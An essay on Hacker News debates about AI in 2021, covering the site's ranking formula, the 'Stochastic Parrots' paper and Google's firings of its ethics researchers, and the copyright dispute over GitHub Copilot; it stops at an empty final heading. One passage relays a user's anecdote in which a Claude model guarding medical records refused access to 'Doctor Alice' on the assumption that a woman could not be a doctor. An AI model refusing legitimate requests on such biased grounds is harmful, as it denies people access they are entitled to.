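# Hacker News debates about AI in 2021

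## How Hacker News worked, and what its users were reacting to in 2021

Hacker News is a discussion site where programmers and startup founders post links and argue about them. Y Combinator, an American firm that invests in young companies, owns it. Paul Graham, one of the firm's founders, launched the site in 2007. Users can post about almost any subject that appeals to a curious reader.

In 2021, Hacker News users argued a good deal about artificial intelligence. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics team, and ten days later a paper likening language models to parrots appeared. Former staff of the AI laboratory OpenAI launched a rival, Anthropic. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, released Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, and users asked whose code it had learned from. In August, researchers at Stanford gave large general-purpose models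 a new name, "foundation models", and some researchers elsewhere objected to it. The comments on these stories record what many technical people thought before the outcomes were known. The record is lopsided, though, and much of that comes from how the site works.

### How a thread forms

A thread is a link or question on Hacker News together with the comments under it. A registered user starts a thread by submitting the link or question, which appears on a page of the newest submissions. If other users upvote it, it can climb to the front page, which holds thirty submissions. Users can't downvote a submission, but they can flag one they think doesn't belong. Enough flags will sink it or remove it from view, though other users can vouch for a removed post and bring it back. Only users with more than 500 points of "karma", roughly the upvotes on a person's own posts minus the downvotes, can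 downvote comments. After two weeks the thread closes to new comments.

Votes and time do most of the ranking. Graham wrote the site's software in Arc, a programming language of his own, and published a version of the code. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) gave an early reading of it: the software raises votes to a power below one and age to a power above one, so that time always wins in the end. To find out whether the live site still followed the published code, Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, recorded the top sixty stories every minute for several days and looked for any that sat lower than they should. Mostly they sat where this formula put them:

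score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Two hours after submission, a story with 101 votes and no penalty has a score of about 3.3, which is 100^0.8 (about 39.8) divided by 4^1.8 (about 12.1). If it gets no more votes, eight hours later the divisor has grown to 12^1.8 (about 87.6) and the score has dropped to 0.45. To keep its old score at that age, the story would need about 1,185 votes, nearly twelve times as many. A story therefore has to collect votes quickly, and one submitted while its likely readers are asleep may never recover.

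Penalties, the last term in the formula, mattered more than Shirriff expected. About 20% of the stories on the front page and 38% of those on the second page carried one. A penalty of 0.4 has the same effect as counting each vote as 0.3 of a vote. Stories from certain popular sites, such as github.com, seemed to start with a penalty. Many other penalties appeared at around nine in the morning, which made Shirriff wonder whether the moderators had just started work, but Shirriff could not tell from the data whether moderators or users' flags had caused them.

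One penalty directly affects stories on heated subjects. In the published code, if a story has more than 20 comments and more comments than votes, its score is multiplied by the square of its ratio of votes to comments. A story with 50 votes and 100 comments would keep a quarter of its score. Shirriff found that the live site applied the penalty at 40 comments, and suspected that it used a harsher formula that cubed the ratio instead of squaring it. An article about Chromebooks fell from fifth place to twenty-second when it received its fortieth comment.

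These measurements are eight years older than the 2021 threads, and the constants may well have changed since, but the factors that affect rank seem to have stayed the same. In January 2026, the Hacker News FAQ listed points, time, user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes "overheated discussions", weighting of particular accounts or sites, and moderator action. The moderator users dealt with in 2021 was Daniel Gackle, who posts as "dang".

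Rank is therefore a poor guide to interest in the AI stories. A product launch that people like gathers votes faster than comments and stays on the front page. A dispute over a firing tends to attract upvotes, flags and angry replies all at once, so strong interest can push it off the front page.

### Threads as evidence

Hacker News shows a story's points to everyone but a comment's points only to its author, so readers of an old thread can't tell how many people supported or opposed a comment. The site orders comments by votes and age, much as it orders stories, and fades the text of those that users have downvoted. A comment near the top in dark type probably had support.

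Commenters are also self-selected, and some have more reason to comment than others. In the Copilot thread, fzaninotto, who had used a test version for two weeks, was "blown away" by the tool and said it guessed the exact code wanted about one time in ten. Another early tester was nearly as enthusiastic. Many of the people replying had not used Copilot and were asking what it could do. The first-hand accounts on launch day therefore came from people to whom GitHub had given early access. Their enthusiasm should be treated with some caution but not dismissed, since they had at least tried the tool. People from the companies under discussion also comment. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time, answered questions in the same thread and told a user worried about lost jobs that "there will always be problems for humans to solve".

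A long thread shows that a subject had people's attention, but not what they thought of it. A thousand comments could come from a thousand people who agree or from fifty who disagree and keep replying to each other. Visual Studio Magazine's *Will AI Replace Developers?*, written in the week of the launch, counted 1,225 comments on the Hacker News thread and 532 on a Reddit one, and described the mood as a revival of old fears that AI would take programmers' jobs. The article reprinted a dozen comments from the two sites, well under 1% of the total, and even those disagreed with one another. One commenter expected programmers to go the way of secretaries, whose work everyone now does for themselves with email and online calendars, while another expected more productive programmers to be in greater demand.

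Points are also noisy. Users submitted one story three times over two days. The first two submissions drew six upvotes between them, and the third drew 437. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a third-party tally of posts about OpenAI, lists two submissions titled "Solving Math Word Problems", both from 29 October 2021, that ended on 56 points and 2. Site policy, rather than luck, may explain part of that gap, because the site buries reposts of a story that has already had attention. Either way, a difference of a few dozen points between two stories means very little.

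There is little research on how Hacker News users respond to AI. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) examined Hacker News stories that linked to AI projects on GitHub. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones, and the study describes the community's attitude as "generally positive" in one place and as neutral in another. Both descriptions can be right if most comments expressed no clear feeling and the rest leaned favourable, which would not be surprising under a link to free software. The result is weak evidence about the 2021 arguments, because people who look at a hobbyist's project are judging whether it works, while the Copilot and Google threads were more often about whether a large company had behaved properly. A user could admire the technology and still be furious about the company's conduct.

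A thread shows only that someone made a particular argument on a particular date, and how others replied. That record is very useful for a history of predictions, because nobody can go back and improve the comment afterwards.

### The Y Combinator connection

Y Combinator, the firm that runs Hacker News, had a link to one of the companies under discussion. Sam Altman, a former president of the firm, led OpenAI in 2021. The post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* includes a December 2020 statement in which Altman, as chief executive, thanked Amodei, who went on to run Anthropic.

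Hacker News describes its staff as editorially independent. Y Combinator gets three privileges on the site: it can post job ads for its startups, those startups get front-page placement when they launch, and their founders' names appear in orange to other Y Combinator alumni. The moderators' stated policy is to intervene less when a story concerns Y Combinator or a company it has funded. It is unclear whether they thought of OpenAI as one of those companies.

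Plushcap lists 28 posts about OpenAI in 2021. The most popular, on the image generator DALL·E, reached 1,266 points, but half finished with five or fewer. That looks like ordinary voting rather than a general effort to promote OpenAI's stories, though the scores can't rule out gentler treatment inside the threads.

### Language models and GPT-3

Most of the year's AI arguments were about large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every word or fragment that might follow. During training, the software compares those probabilities with what actually came next in the text and adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation slightly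 more likely. It repeats this across a large share of the public internet.

The model writes by picking a likely next piece of text, adding it, and predicting again from the longer text. No step checks whether a sentence is true. If the model has learned facts, grammar or some grasp of what words mean, it has done so because they help with prediction. People disagreed in 2021 about how much a model could learn this way, and many of the arguments on Hacker News came from that disagreement.

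OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019. It could continue a passage from an opening prompt. GPT-3 followed in June 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its prose was more fluent, but the bigger surprise was that it could perform tasks from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Given some English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, it would translate the new one into French, with no change to its parameters. Until then, developers had usually trained a big network on an enormous amount of data and then "fine-tuned" it, which means training it further for a particular task. Marcus and Davis (2021) describe this practice in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*

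GPT-3 had learned mostly from ordinary language, yet it could write some code. In *GitHub Copilot* (2021), a blog post from the week after Copilot's launch, a programmer recalled an earlier demonstration by Sharif Shameem in which GPT-3 turned written comments into a small web application. Readers who had seen that demonstration already knew that a model could write code, but were surprised by how much more Copilot could do. In August, Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) reported that researchers were building other systems on top of models like GPT-3, and that biases in the original model could spread to all of them.

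Few people could inspect any of this themselves. Microsoft announced in September 2020 that it had exclusive access to GPT-3's underlying model. Everyone else had to send text to OpenAI's servers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and until November 2021 there was a waiting list even for the API. This may help explain why Hacker News users welcomed much smaller open substitutes so warmly. According to Plushcap, GPT-Neo, whose larger version had 2.7 billion parameters, reached 561 points in March 2021, and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J reached 636 in July. Both scored higher than OpenAI's announcement of Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on public code, which got 372 in August. Points are weak evidence of what users preferred, but a preference for models that people could download and run would fit the complaints about control that came up later in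 the year.

### The events of 2021 in order

The point totals come from Plushcap and the comment count from Visual Studio Magazine. In Plushcap's tally of GitHub stories from 2021 to 2024, the Copilot story scored highest with 2,905 points, over a thousand more than the next.

- 19 February: Google fires Margaret Mitchell, as Kahn (2021) reports the same day in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*.
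- 1 March: Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) publish *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.
- 28 May: Anthropic (2021) announces that it has raised $124 million.
- 29 June: GitHub (2021) releases Copilot as a technical preview with a limited number of places. Thread: 2,905 points, with 1,225 comments by 30 June.
- July: OpenAI researchers publish their paper on Codex, the model that powers Copilot.
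- 10 August: OpenAI offers Codex to outside developers through its API. Thread: 372 points.
- 16 August: Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) post *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*.

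## "Stochastic parrots" and the firing of Margaret Mitchell

Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, and both worked on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Neither was still employed at Google when it was formally published. The paper and the dismissals are better judged separately, though many people judged them together. The paper's quality does not show whether Google mistreated the two researchers or whether they broke company rules.

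### What the paper argued

Developers had spent three years building ever larger language models because larger ones did better on tests. Bender and colleagues asked what harm that growth caused and who suffered it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses energy use, citing an earlier study by the computer scientist Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That model was an unusual case because its training included a "neural architecture search", in which software tries many network designs to find a good one. Training BERT, an earlier Google language model, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Strubell's group also estimated that using such a search to gain 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality,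 added $150,000 in computing costs. Bender and colleagues thought the environmental harm fell on people who were unlikely to benefit from the models. They pointed out that the sea will probably cover the Maldives by 2100, yet nobody was building models of that size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

The 284-tonne estimate was far too high. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and got about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell's group had assumed that the search trained full-sized models on ordinary hardware, but Google had used small trial models on more efficient machines. The correction removes the most striking number in the Parrots paper, but training a large model can still emit a lot of carbon. Patterson's group estimated about 552 tonnes for GPT-3.

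Bender and colleagues also traced how each step of collecting training text narrows whose views it represents, so even a huge sample of the web doesn't represent everyone. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. It filtered a much larger crawl of the web for GPT-3, keeping pages that resembled GPT-2's. Another big dataset excluded any page containing one of about 400 banned words, most of them to do with sex. This removed pornography, and probably also many pages that LGBTQ people had written for each other. A model trained on what remains absorbs the prejudices of the groups that dominate it. It may also preserve those prejudices after social movements have changed how people talk, because retraining a large model is too expensive to do often.

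Datasets had also grown too big to document after the fact, a problem Bender and colleagues called "documentation debt". They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as could be documented within that budget.

The paper's name comes from its argument about meaning. People work out what a speaker wants to convey by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do this automatically, even with text that nobody meant. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model learns only from the forms of words, so any meaning readers find in its output comes from the readers themselves. They defined a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance) as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" seen in its training data, according to how likely those forms are to combine, "but without any reference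 to meaning".

Readers who make this mistake assume that someone is accountable for the text. Bender and colleagues cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". As such software becomes more fluent, readers get fewer clues that it has made an error.

### Goldberg's criticism

The final version of "Stochastic Parrots" was circulating by January 2021. Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli researcher in language processing, had read an earlier draft and thought the final one was much better. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he endorsed most of the paper's content but made two complaints.

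One objection was that size was the wrong target. A small model can also waste energy, learn from bad text and produce slurs, so a campaign against large models might persuade people that small ones are safe. Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the amount of training data. Goldberg answered that the paper showed only that a lot of data doesn't guarantee quality, not that it does harm.

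Much of this is right, but Goldberg overreached in claiming that none of the paper's concerns was really about size. Bender and colleagues cite a finding that larger models are more likely than smaller ones to reveal personal information from their training data. Under Goldberg's post, a commenter called DeNeutoy added that size makes a model harder to understand. Researchers could exhaustively search a model with 100 parameters, but not one with billions.

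Goldberg's other complaint was political: "Stochastic Parrots" seemed to favour models that describe the world as it should be, without admitting that others might prefer models of language as people actually use it. A model that has never seen a slur in its training data can't recognise abuse, and a scholar studying old texts may need a model that reflects their prejudices. A day later Goldberg conceded that the passage could be read as a list of things to watch for rather than a set of rules, and that this reading left little to disagree with. Another commenter, deving09, objected that the paper never made the proposals Goldberg was attacking.

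deving09 has the better argument about slurs. Bender and colleagues criticised blanket word filters partly because the filters remove text in which people reclaim slurs. They also acknowledged that building a definition of acceptable language into a product is "necessarily political". Goldberg's criticism that they gave almost no space to people who would choose differently is stronger.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

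Google wanted the authors to retract the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, according to Schwab (2021) in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*. Wired (2021) reports that Gebru replied to the internal criticisms without knowing who had made them. When Megan Kacholia, a Google research executive, pressed for confirmation that the authors would withdraw the paper or remove the names, Gebru sent two emails, one of them to try to end the dispute.

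Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, then told staff that Gebru had made demands and offered to leave and "work on an end date" if Google refused them. In the message, which Slashdot's *Google Fires AI Ethics Co-Lead Timnit Gebru* (2020) reproduces, he wrote that Google accepted her "decision to resign". Dean also complained that she had emailed hundreds of colleagues telling them to stop work on diversity programmes. Gebru says Google fired her. Dean's wording gives her some support, since a person who offers to agree a leaving date hasn't yet left, and Google ended her job at once. But by Dean's account she did threaten to leave, and Google was free to refuse her demands.

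In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of its systems (Kahn, 2021, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*). A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru and harassed her (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). According to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021), she used an automated script for the search. Google fired her five weeks after the lockout, saying she had breached its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021). Mitchell saw the firing as retaliation. In a tweet quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she wrote that Gebru's firing had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished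 for that trauma".

Both sides may have been describing the same act, since a script that collects emails to support one colleague's complaint could easily copy other people's private messages too. Most large companies would treat that as a serious breach, whatever the motive. It is less clear whether Google would have acted as severely against someone who had not embarrassed it. Google finished its investigation of Gebru's exit on the day it fired Mitchell, but Axios reported that it did not release the findings.

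More than a thousand Google employees signed a letter demanding an explanation of Gebru's treatment, according to the London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots*. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", and according to a note in the paper, employers made some authors remove their names. In a 2022 talk, Bender credited Mitchell and three others who do not appear on the title page.

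### The argument on Hacker News

In late February 2021, Hacker News users discussed an essay titled "Is Google's AI research about to implode?" David Sumpter, the professor who wrote it, treated Gebru's firing as a symptom of deeper problems at Google, and he joined the thread to defend his essay. Because commenters were responding to the essay and its provocative headline, the thread is a poor guide to what the site as a whole thought of Mitchell's firing or the paper.

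Comments on the dismissals were mostly hostile to the two researchers and focused on loyalty and temperament. The user high_derivative suggested that Google was getting rid of "toxic activists". RcouF1uZ4gsC asked who would want a colleague in the habit of accusing other researchers of racism. Users said very little about the documents Google accused Mitchell of taking, the one charge that might have justified a dismissal. The top comment, by dealforager, rejected the idea of an implosion but added that this didn't mean agreeing with the firing.

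Users also criticized the paper itself. paulsutter quoted Dean's explanation that it described risks without offering ways to reduce them. refenestrator called it a "nothing burger" that restated known problems and proposed "zero solutions", and mlthoughts2018 mocked it for comparing the energy used to train GPT with car trips. The published version contains no comparison with car trips, and it does recommend documenting datasets, consulting the people a system might harm and holding "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It also raises the idea of watermarking synthetic text. The critics may have been thinking of the draft that Google's reviewers saw, which Goldberg also thought weaker, and Dean's complaint may have been fair to that draft. But as dominotw objected, a researcher who finds a problem may not know how to fix it.

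Users were more thoughtful about whether a company can employ its own critics. Fmajid thought ethics research had no connection to Google's profits, so managers had little reason to care about unrest among the researchers. Tkgally replied that the research protected profits in the long run, because products that treat some groups unfairly invite lawsuits and regulation. Pyrale thought it gave Google a credible voice when governments write laws. But it can only do that if outsiders believe the researchers are free to publish unwelcome findings, and Google had just given them reason to doubt it. Bo1024, who worked in the research community, said Microsoft's reputation still suffered because it had closed a laboratory without warning years before, and that researchers would not forget this episode either.

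The paper's subject sharpened the conflict because Gebru and Mitchell were questioning a technology central to Google's business. Schwab noted that Google was using language models in almost every English search, and karmasimida guessed in the thread that BERT had earned the company billions.

### Do language models work without meaning?

Some users in that thread criticized the idea of understanding itself. The user ppod complained that people use the word "understand" for whatever "magic stuff" they believe humans can do and machines can't. Another, throwaway316943, thought a language model was supposed to parrot its data, and that much casual human conversation worked the same way.

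Bender had already illustrated the difference in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller. In their example, two people on separate islands send each other messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting their replies, but it has never seen anything they talk about. Bender and Koller argued that if one islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would not be able to explain. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, segyges points out that this prediction has failed, since some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. Bender and Koller also said that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of real objects, and catapult instructions don't refute that claim.

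Mathematics is a hard test of the paper's claim that readers supply the coherence. A sympathetic reader can find sense in a vague paragraph, but a proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows. In a Hacker News thread from May 2026, users cited new proofs by AI and its gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By July they were citing a language model's solution to one of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved far more famous problems later that year, in some cases with computer-checked proofs. Generous reading can't explain those results, and "haphazardly" is a poor description of a process that produces long chains of correct reasoning.

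Proofs are weaker evidence about whether a model connects words to things in the world. A program can check a formal proof because its validity depends only on its form, so a system that knew nothing about coconuts could in principle write one. In a June 2026 thread, plastic-enjoyer concluded that proving theorems had never required understanding. Legend2440 called that circular, since it rules out in advance anything a model could do to show understanding. The objection is a good one, because if no performance could count as evidence, the claim about meaning is a choice of definition and can't be used to predict what models will fail to do.

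Training has also changed since "Stochastic Parrots", which was about systems trained to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct answer or working code. Some of the 2026 progress may come from reinforcement learning, so that progress doesn't show exactly how far prediction alone can go. The catapult case is useful here because segyges restricted it to text prediction.

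The mathematical results count against another of the paper's doubts. Bender and colleagues asked whether the effort to beat language tests with ever larger models was leading researchers "down the garden path". Judging by what the resulting systems can do, it wasn't. But proofs have no bearing on how much energy training uses, whose views the web over-represents, whether anyone has documented the data, or who is answerable for what a chatbot tells its users.

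In the June thread, laweijfmvo copied out five of those warnings from an article about the paper, and users treated them separately. Laweijfmvo doubted the warnings about understanding and bias but accepted the one about the environment. On bias, ipython described a test from about a year earlier in which a Claude model was guarding medical records. When ipython claimed to be "Doctor Alice", the model refused access on the grounds that Alice was a woman and so couldn't be a doctor. Tptacek asked whether ipython had tried the same test with the sexes reversed. This is a single anecdote without a control, but it closely matches the paper's example of text that treats "doctor" as if it meant a man. Tptacek thought such bias would matter a great deal in credit decisions but very little in most everyday use.

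### What the phrase came to mean

The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. Tyson recalls in *LLM?* that Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". By 2026 the authors were explaining what they had meant. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) presents the phrase as a name for the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language, which people make because they associate the two. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the paper does warn about this mistake but that the phrase was not coined for it. In the essay that prompted the May thread, Bender denied that the phrase was an empirical hypothesis. Several users thought this was a retreat. One asked how a phrase with no empirical content could help people understand a real technology, while another defended the phrase as a plain description of how the models work.

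An interview with Bender set off another Hacker News thread in early July. Bender said that "stochastic parrots" was never an insult, and a user replied that nobody calls parroting a compliment. Some participants agreed that language models were stochastic parrots but said that stochastic parrots had turned out to be "incredibly useful". Others applied the phrase to people who speak in catchphrases, or objected that parrots are clever birds. One user estimated that over 99% of people using the phrase were simply against AI, and took its use as a signal to stop listening. Another thought that most people who used it as a criticism by then were referring to AI's social and environmental harms, not its abilities.

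The most unusual complaint came from a user who wanted an immediate worldwide pause in AI research. This user thought the phrase "stochastic parrots" had misled AI's opponents into believing that the models were only a fancy autocomplete and nothing serious to worry about, leaving them unable to prevent the worst outcomes.

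## Copilot, copyright and open-source licences

A programmer who accepts a suggestion from Copilot may be putting someone else's code into a product and selling it. GitHub had tried to measure this risk before it launched the tool.

### How Codex learned to write code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built Codex from GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters. In May 2020, OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories (projects' stores of code). It removed files that were probably machine-generated, which left 159 gigabytes, and trained the models to predict the next piece of each file.

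"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" describes a test of Codex on 164 short programming problems, which were written by hand because GitHub already held answers to many published ones. A solution counted only if it passed every test for that problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. When Codex had 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of them.

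Copilot ran on a separate production version of Codex. As a programmer typed, an editor extension sent the code and comments to GitHub's servers, and the model sent back a line or a whole function.

### How often Copilot copied

At launch, GitHub's website said that about 0.1% of Copilot's suggestions might contain snippets copied word for word from the training data. The figure came from an internal trial in which nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work. GitHub (2021) took the 453,780 Python suggestions from that trial and searched the training code for matching runs of at least 60 "words" (roughly six lines of code), counting each bracket or punctuation mark as a word. It found matches for 473 suggestions, or 0.1%.

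Removing near-duplicates left 185 of these, and 144 of those were repetitive filler, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that almost anyone would write the same way. GitHub called the remaining 41 "recitations", about one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool. All 41 appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot tended to recite when a file was nearly empty and provided little context. In one case, it began a blank file with the text of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which had appeared some 700,000 times in its training data. TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright* argued that the most important finding was that the copied code was so common.

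In the launch thread, the user rictic compared the risk of recitation to drawing ten marbles a day from a bag in which one in a thousand was red, and calculated a 92.6% chance of drawing a red one within a working year. Ten suggestions a day was far too low an estimate, since people in the trial each received about 1,150 a week. At the trial's rate of recitation, someone who wrote Python all year would see about five recitations, most of them boilerplate.

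A bigger weakness of the 0.1% figure is that it covers only exact matches. If Copilot copied a function but renamed the variables to fit the user's program, the run of matching words would break and the search could miss it. The user bogwog made this complaint on launch day, adding that nobody can escape the GPL "by renaming some variables".

### Friedman's two claims

When asked about licensing in the launch thread, Nat Friedman, posting as natfriedman, said that "training ML systems on public data is fair use" and that "the output belongs to the operator, just like with a compiler".

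Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Friedman's first claim, if correct, would answer many complaints, because someone who needs no permission need not obey the conditions attached to it. Open-source programmers care about those conditions. A copyleft licence such as the GPL requires anyone who distributes work derived from the code to do so on the same terms. A permissive licence such as MIT allows almost any reuse that keeps the copyright notice.

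Many replies objected to the word "public". abn120 said that GitHub had trained on copyrighted work that often took years to write, not on public data like sports results. user-the-name asked whether anyone could now train a model on leaked Windows source code. When patrickthebold asked what "public" meant, 6gvONxR4sf7o answered that in machine learning it usually meant anything the public could get hold of, even if it was pirated, and gave the Books3 collection of books as an example.

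Others objected that the claim was too broad. qihqi pointed out that "nearest neighbour" search is also machine learning. Such a system keeps its training examples and looks up the closest one, so if all training were fair use, storing and retrieving exact copies would be too. visarga replied that a neural network doesn't hold a complete copy of its data. That distinction is fair for most of what a network learns, but much less so for passages it can reproduce word for word. deepnash argued that Microsoft could then copy the Linux kernel without following the GPL, by training a large network until it memorised the repository and calling the output fair use, which critics called laundering.

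dylannorthrup replied by going through the fair-use factors, arguing that Copilot would be a commercial product, that its makers had used whole works, and that it might take business from the programmers whose code it had learned from. dylannorthrup added that fair use is a defence, so nobody knows whether it applies until a court has ruled.

Copilot's defenders mostly compared it to a person. tremon argued that every programmer has learned from copyrighted code, and nobody thinks this taints everything they write. dkarras asked how anyone could know that a simple function they wrote didn't match some GPL code. krainboltgreene replied that people who write such a function aren't typing out a memorised GPL version character by character. The comparison has some merit, but it can't excuse verbatim reproduction, because a person who recites someone else's code from memory can infringe copyright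 too.

Friedman's second claim, which compared Copilot to a compiler, was weaker. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a computer can run, and its maker gets no rights in the result. According to lovich, the analogy settled who owns the output as between GitHub and its users. But it doesn't settle anything between those users and the people whose code Copilot had learned from. As tlamponi objected, someone who compiles the Linux kernel still has to obey the GPL, because ownership of the compiled program depends on who owns the source code. With Copilot, some of that source code may come from someone other than the user.

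### Snippets, terms of service and TabNine

As the argument continued in early July, some users defended GitHub by citing the wording of the licences. The MIT licence requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software", so they argued that a few borrowed lines might not trigger the requirement. Others answered that Copilot could produce whole blocks, and that GitHub had built a system to take small pieces from very many projects. One user asked whether copying a project's worth of code from a thousand projects was any better than copying one project.

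GitHub's terms of service gave it another possible defence. Users who upload code grant the company the right to store, parse and analyse it as needed to run the service, "including improving the Service over time". Whether a separate paid product counts as improving the service is debatable. People also often upload code written by others, and they can't grant rights they don't have, however the terms are worded.

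One user wondered why Copilot surprised anyone, since a smaller company's tool, TabNine, had done much the same thing for years with similar data. TabNine's maker said the tool had more than a million users. Another user replied that TabNine finished a line, while Copilot could write dozens of lines from a description. That difference explains some of the anger, but Microsoft's ownership of Copilot probably explains more. Several users were annoyed that a rich company that had courted open-source programmers would charge them for a product built from their work while keeping its own code out of the training data.

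### The Quake III function

On 2 July 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording of Copilot writing out a famous function from the 1999 game Quake III Arena, including the original comments, one of which contains a swear word. Copilot then added the wrong licence notice. The game's developer, id Software, had released the code under the GPL in 2005.

The function quickly estimates 1/√x, which a 3D game needs constantly to calculate lighting. Computers store a fractional number as a pattern of bits that, read as a whole number, roughly tracks the number's logarithm. The function halves that whole number and subtracts the result from a constant, written 0x5f3759df, which gives a first guess y. It then improves the guess once:

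new y = y × (1.5 − 0.5 × x × y²)

For x = 4, the first guess is about 0.483 and the improved one about 0.4992. The true answer is 0.5.

Commenters under the blog post *GitHub Copilot and Copyright* disagreed about whether this code could be copyrighted. One called it essentially a mathematical formula, which copyright doesn't protect, and added that id Software hadn't written the original and so couldn't license it. Another called it a clever hack and "clearly copyrightable". Copyright doesn't cover the method, so anyone may use the constant and the correction step. But it can cover the way a particular programmer wrote them down, including the comments, which don't affect the calculation. If id Software didn't write the code, that affects who could sue, but copyright could still protect it.

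The example also weakens the compiler analogy, because the function wasn't in anything the programmer typed. Many projects include the function, so the example fits GitHub's finding that Copilot mostly recites what "everybody quotes". But popularity is poor evidence that code is free to take. As another commenter pointed out, a passage may recur in many GPL projects because an expert wrote it and the GPL lets those projects share it.

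A programmer who accepted the suggestion could have shipped GPL code without knowing it. In the launch thread, marcan_42 had warned that anyone who did so should plan to release the whole project under the GPL. hakre disagreed, and was probably right, because the owner can sue for infringement but the programmer can usually respond by removing the code. visarga had suggested blocking any function that matched the training data, and GitHub later added an optional filter for longer matches. ipsum2 had already pointed out that a copy with a few changes would get past this kind of check.

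### "All public GitHub code"

When Copilot launched, iandanforth asked whether GitHub had trained it only on code that didn't require attribution. Some people assumed that GitHub had at least left out code with the strictest licences. In July, Nora Tindall reported that GitHub's support staff had confirmed by email that the company used all public code on the site, regardless of licence. Rian Hunter, whose objection also reached Hacker News, called this unauthorised use and complained that Copilot passed copyrighted code to customers without telling them its licence.

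Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who then published as Julia Reda, defended Copilot. *GitHub Copilot and Copyright* quotes the main arguments. Reda argued that American courts had treated large-scale copying by machines as fair use since the Google Books case, and that the snippets Copilot reproduced were probably too short to be original enough for protection. Reda also argued that Copilot's output couldn't be a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one), because only a human can create a "work". Reda was astonished that free-software supporters wanted copyright read as broadly as possible, when press publishers had lobbied for control over single sentences from their articles.

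The warning about publishers is Reda's best point, since a rule strong enough to stop Copilot would also stop a lot of harmless reuse. The argument about machines is the weakest, because a photocopier's copies can infringe even though it isn't an author either. As one commenter replied, the free-software side's position wasn't astonishing. Copyleft depends on copyright, and its supporters have always used strong copyright to stop companies from making free code proprietary.

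The blog post also quotes the view that a 2019 European Union directive seemed to make such training legal unless the owner opted out. This partly answers croes, who had asked what happens in countries without fair use.

At the end of July the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, announced that it would pay for papers on the subject. Donald Robertson wrote that it had received many inquiries and that there were few simple answers. The foundation wanted to know whether training was fair use, whether the snippets infringed copyright, and whether the arrangement might be unfair even if it was legal, a concern that had angered many users from the start.

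### Predictions about programming

Users in the launch thread also guessed how far the technology would go. jostmey suspected that Copilot could be only as good as its examples, and that "this AI will never generate novel algorithms". timkam thought inventing algorithms would need a different kind of AI, because someone has to prove what an algorithm can do and software couldn't yet automate the mathematics. In June 2023, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a system called AlphaDev in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. AlphaDev built short sorting programs one low-level instruction at a time, and its training rewarded programs that sorted correctly and ran quickly. Some of the results were shorter and faster than the best human-written versions, and the maintainers of LLVM's libc++, a widely used C++ library, added AlphaDev's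 routines to it. jostmey had written about "this AI", and had gone on to predict that reinforcement learning, with a program scoring the code that a model wrote, would overcome the limitation. Read that way, the comment was one of the better forecasts in the thread, though as a claim about all AI it failed in just under two years.

### What the courts have decided

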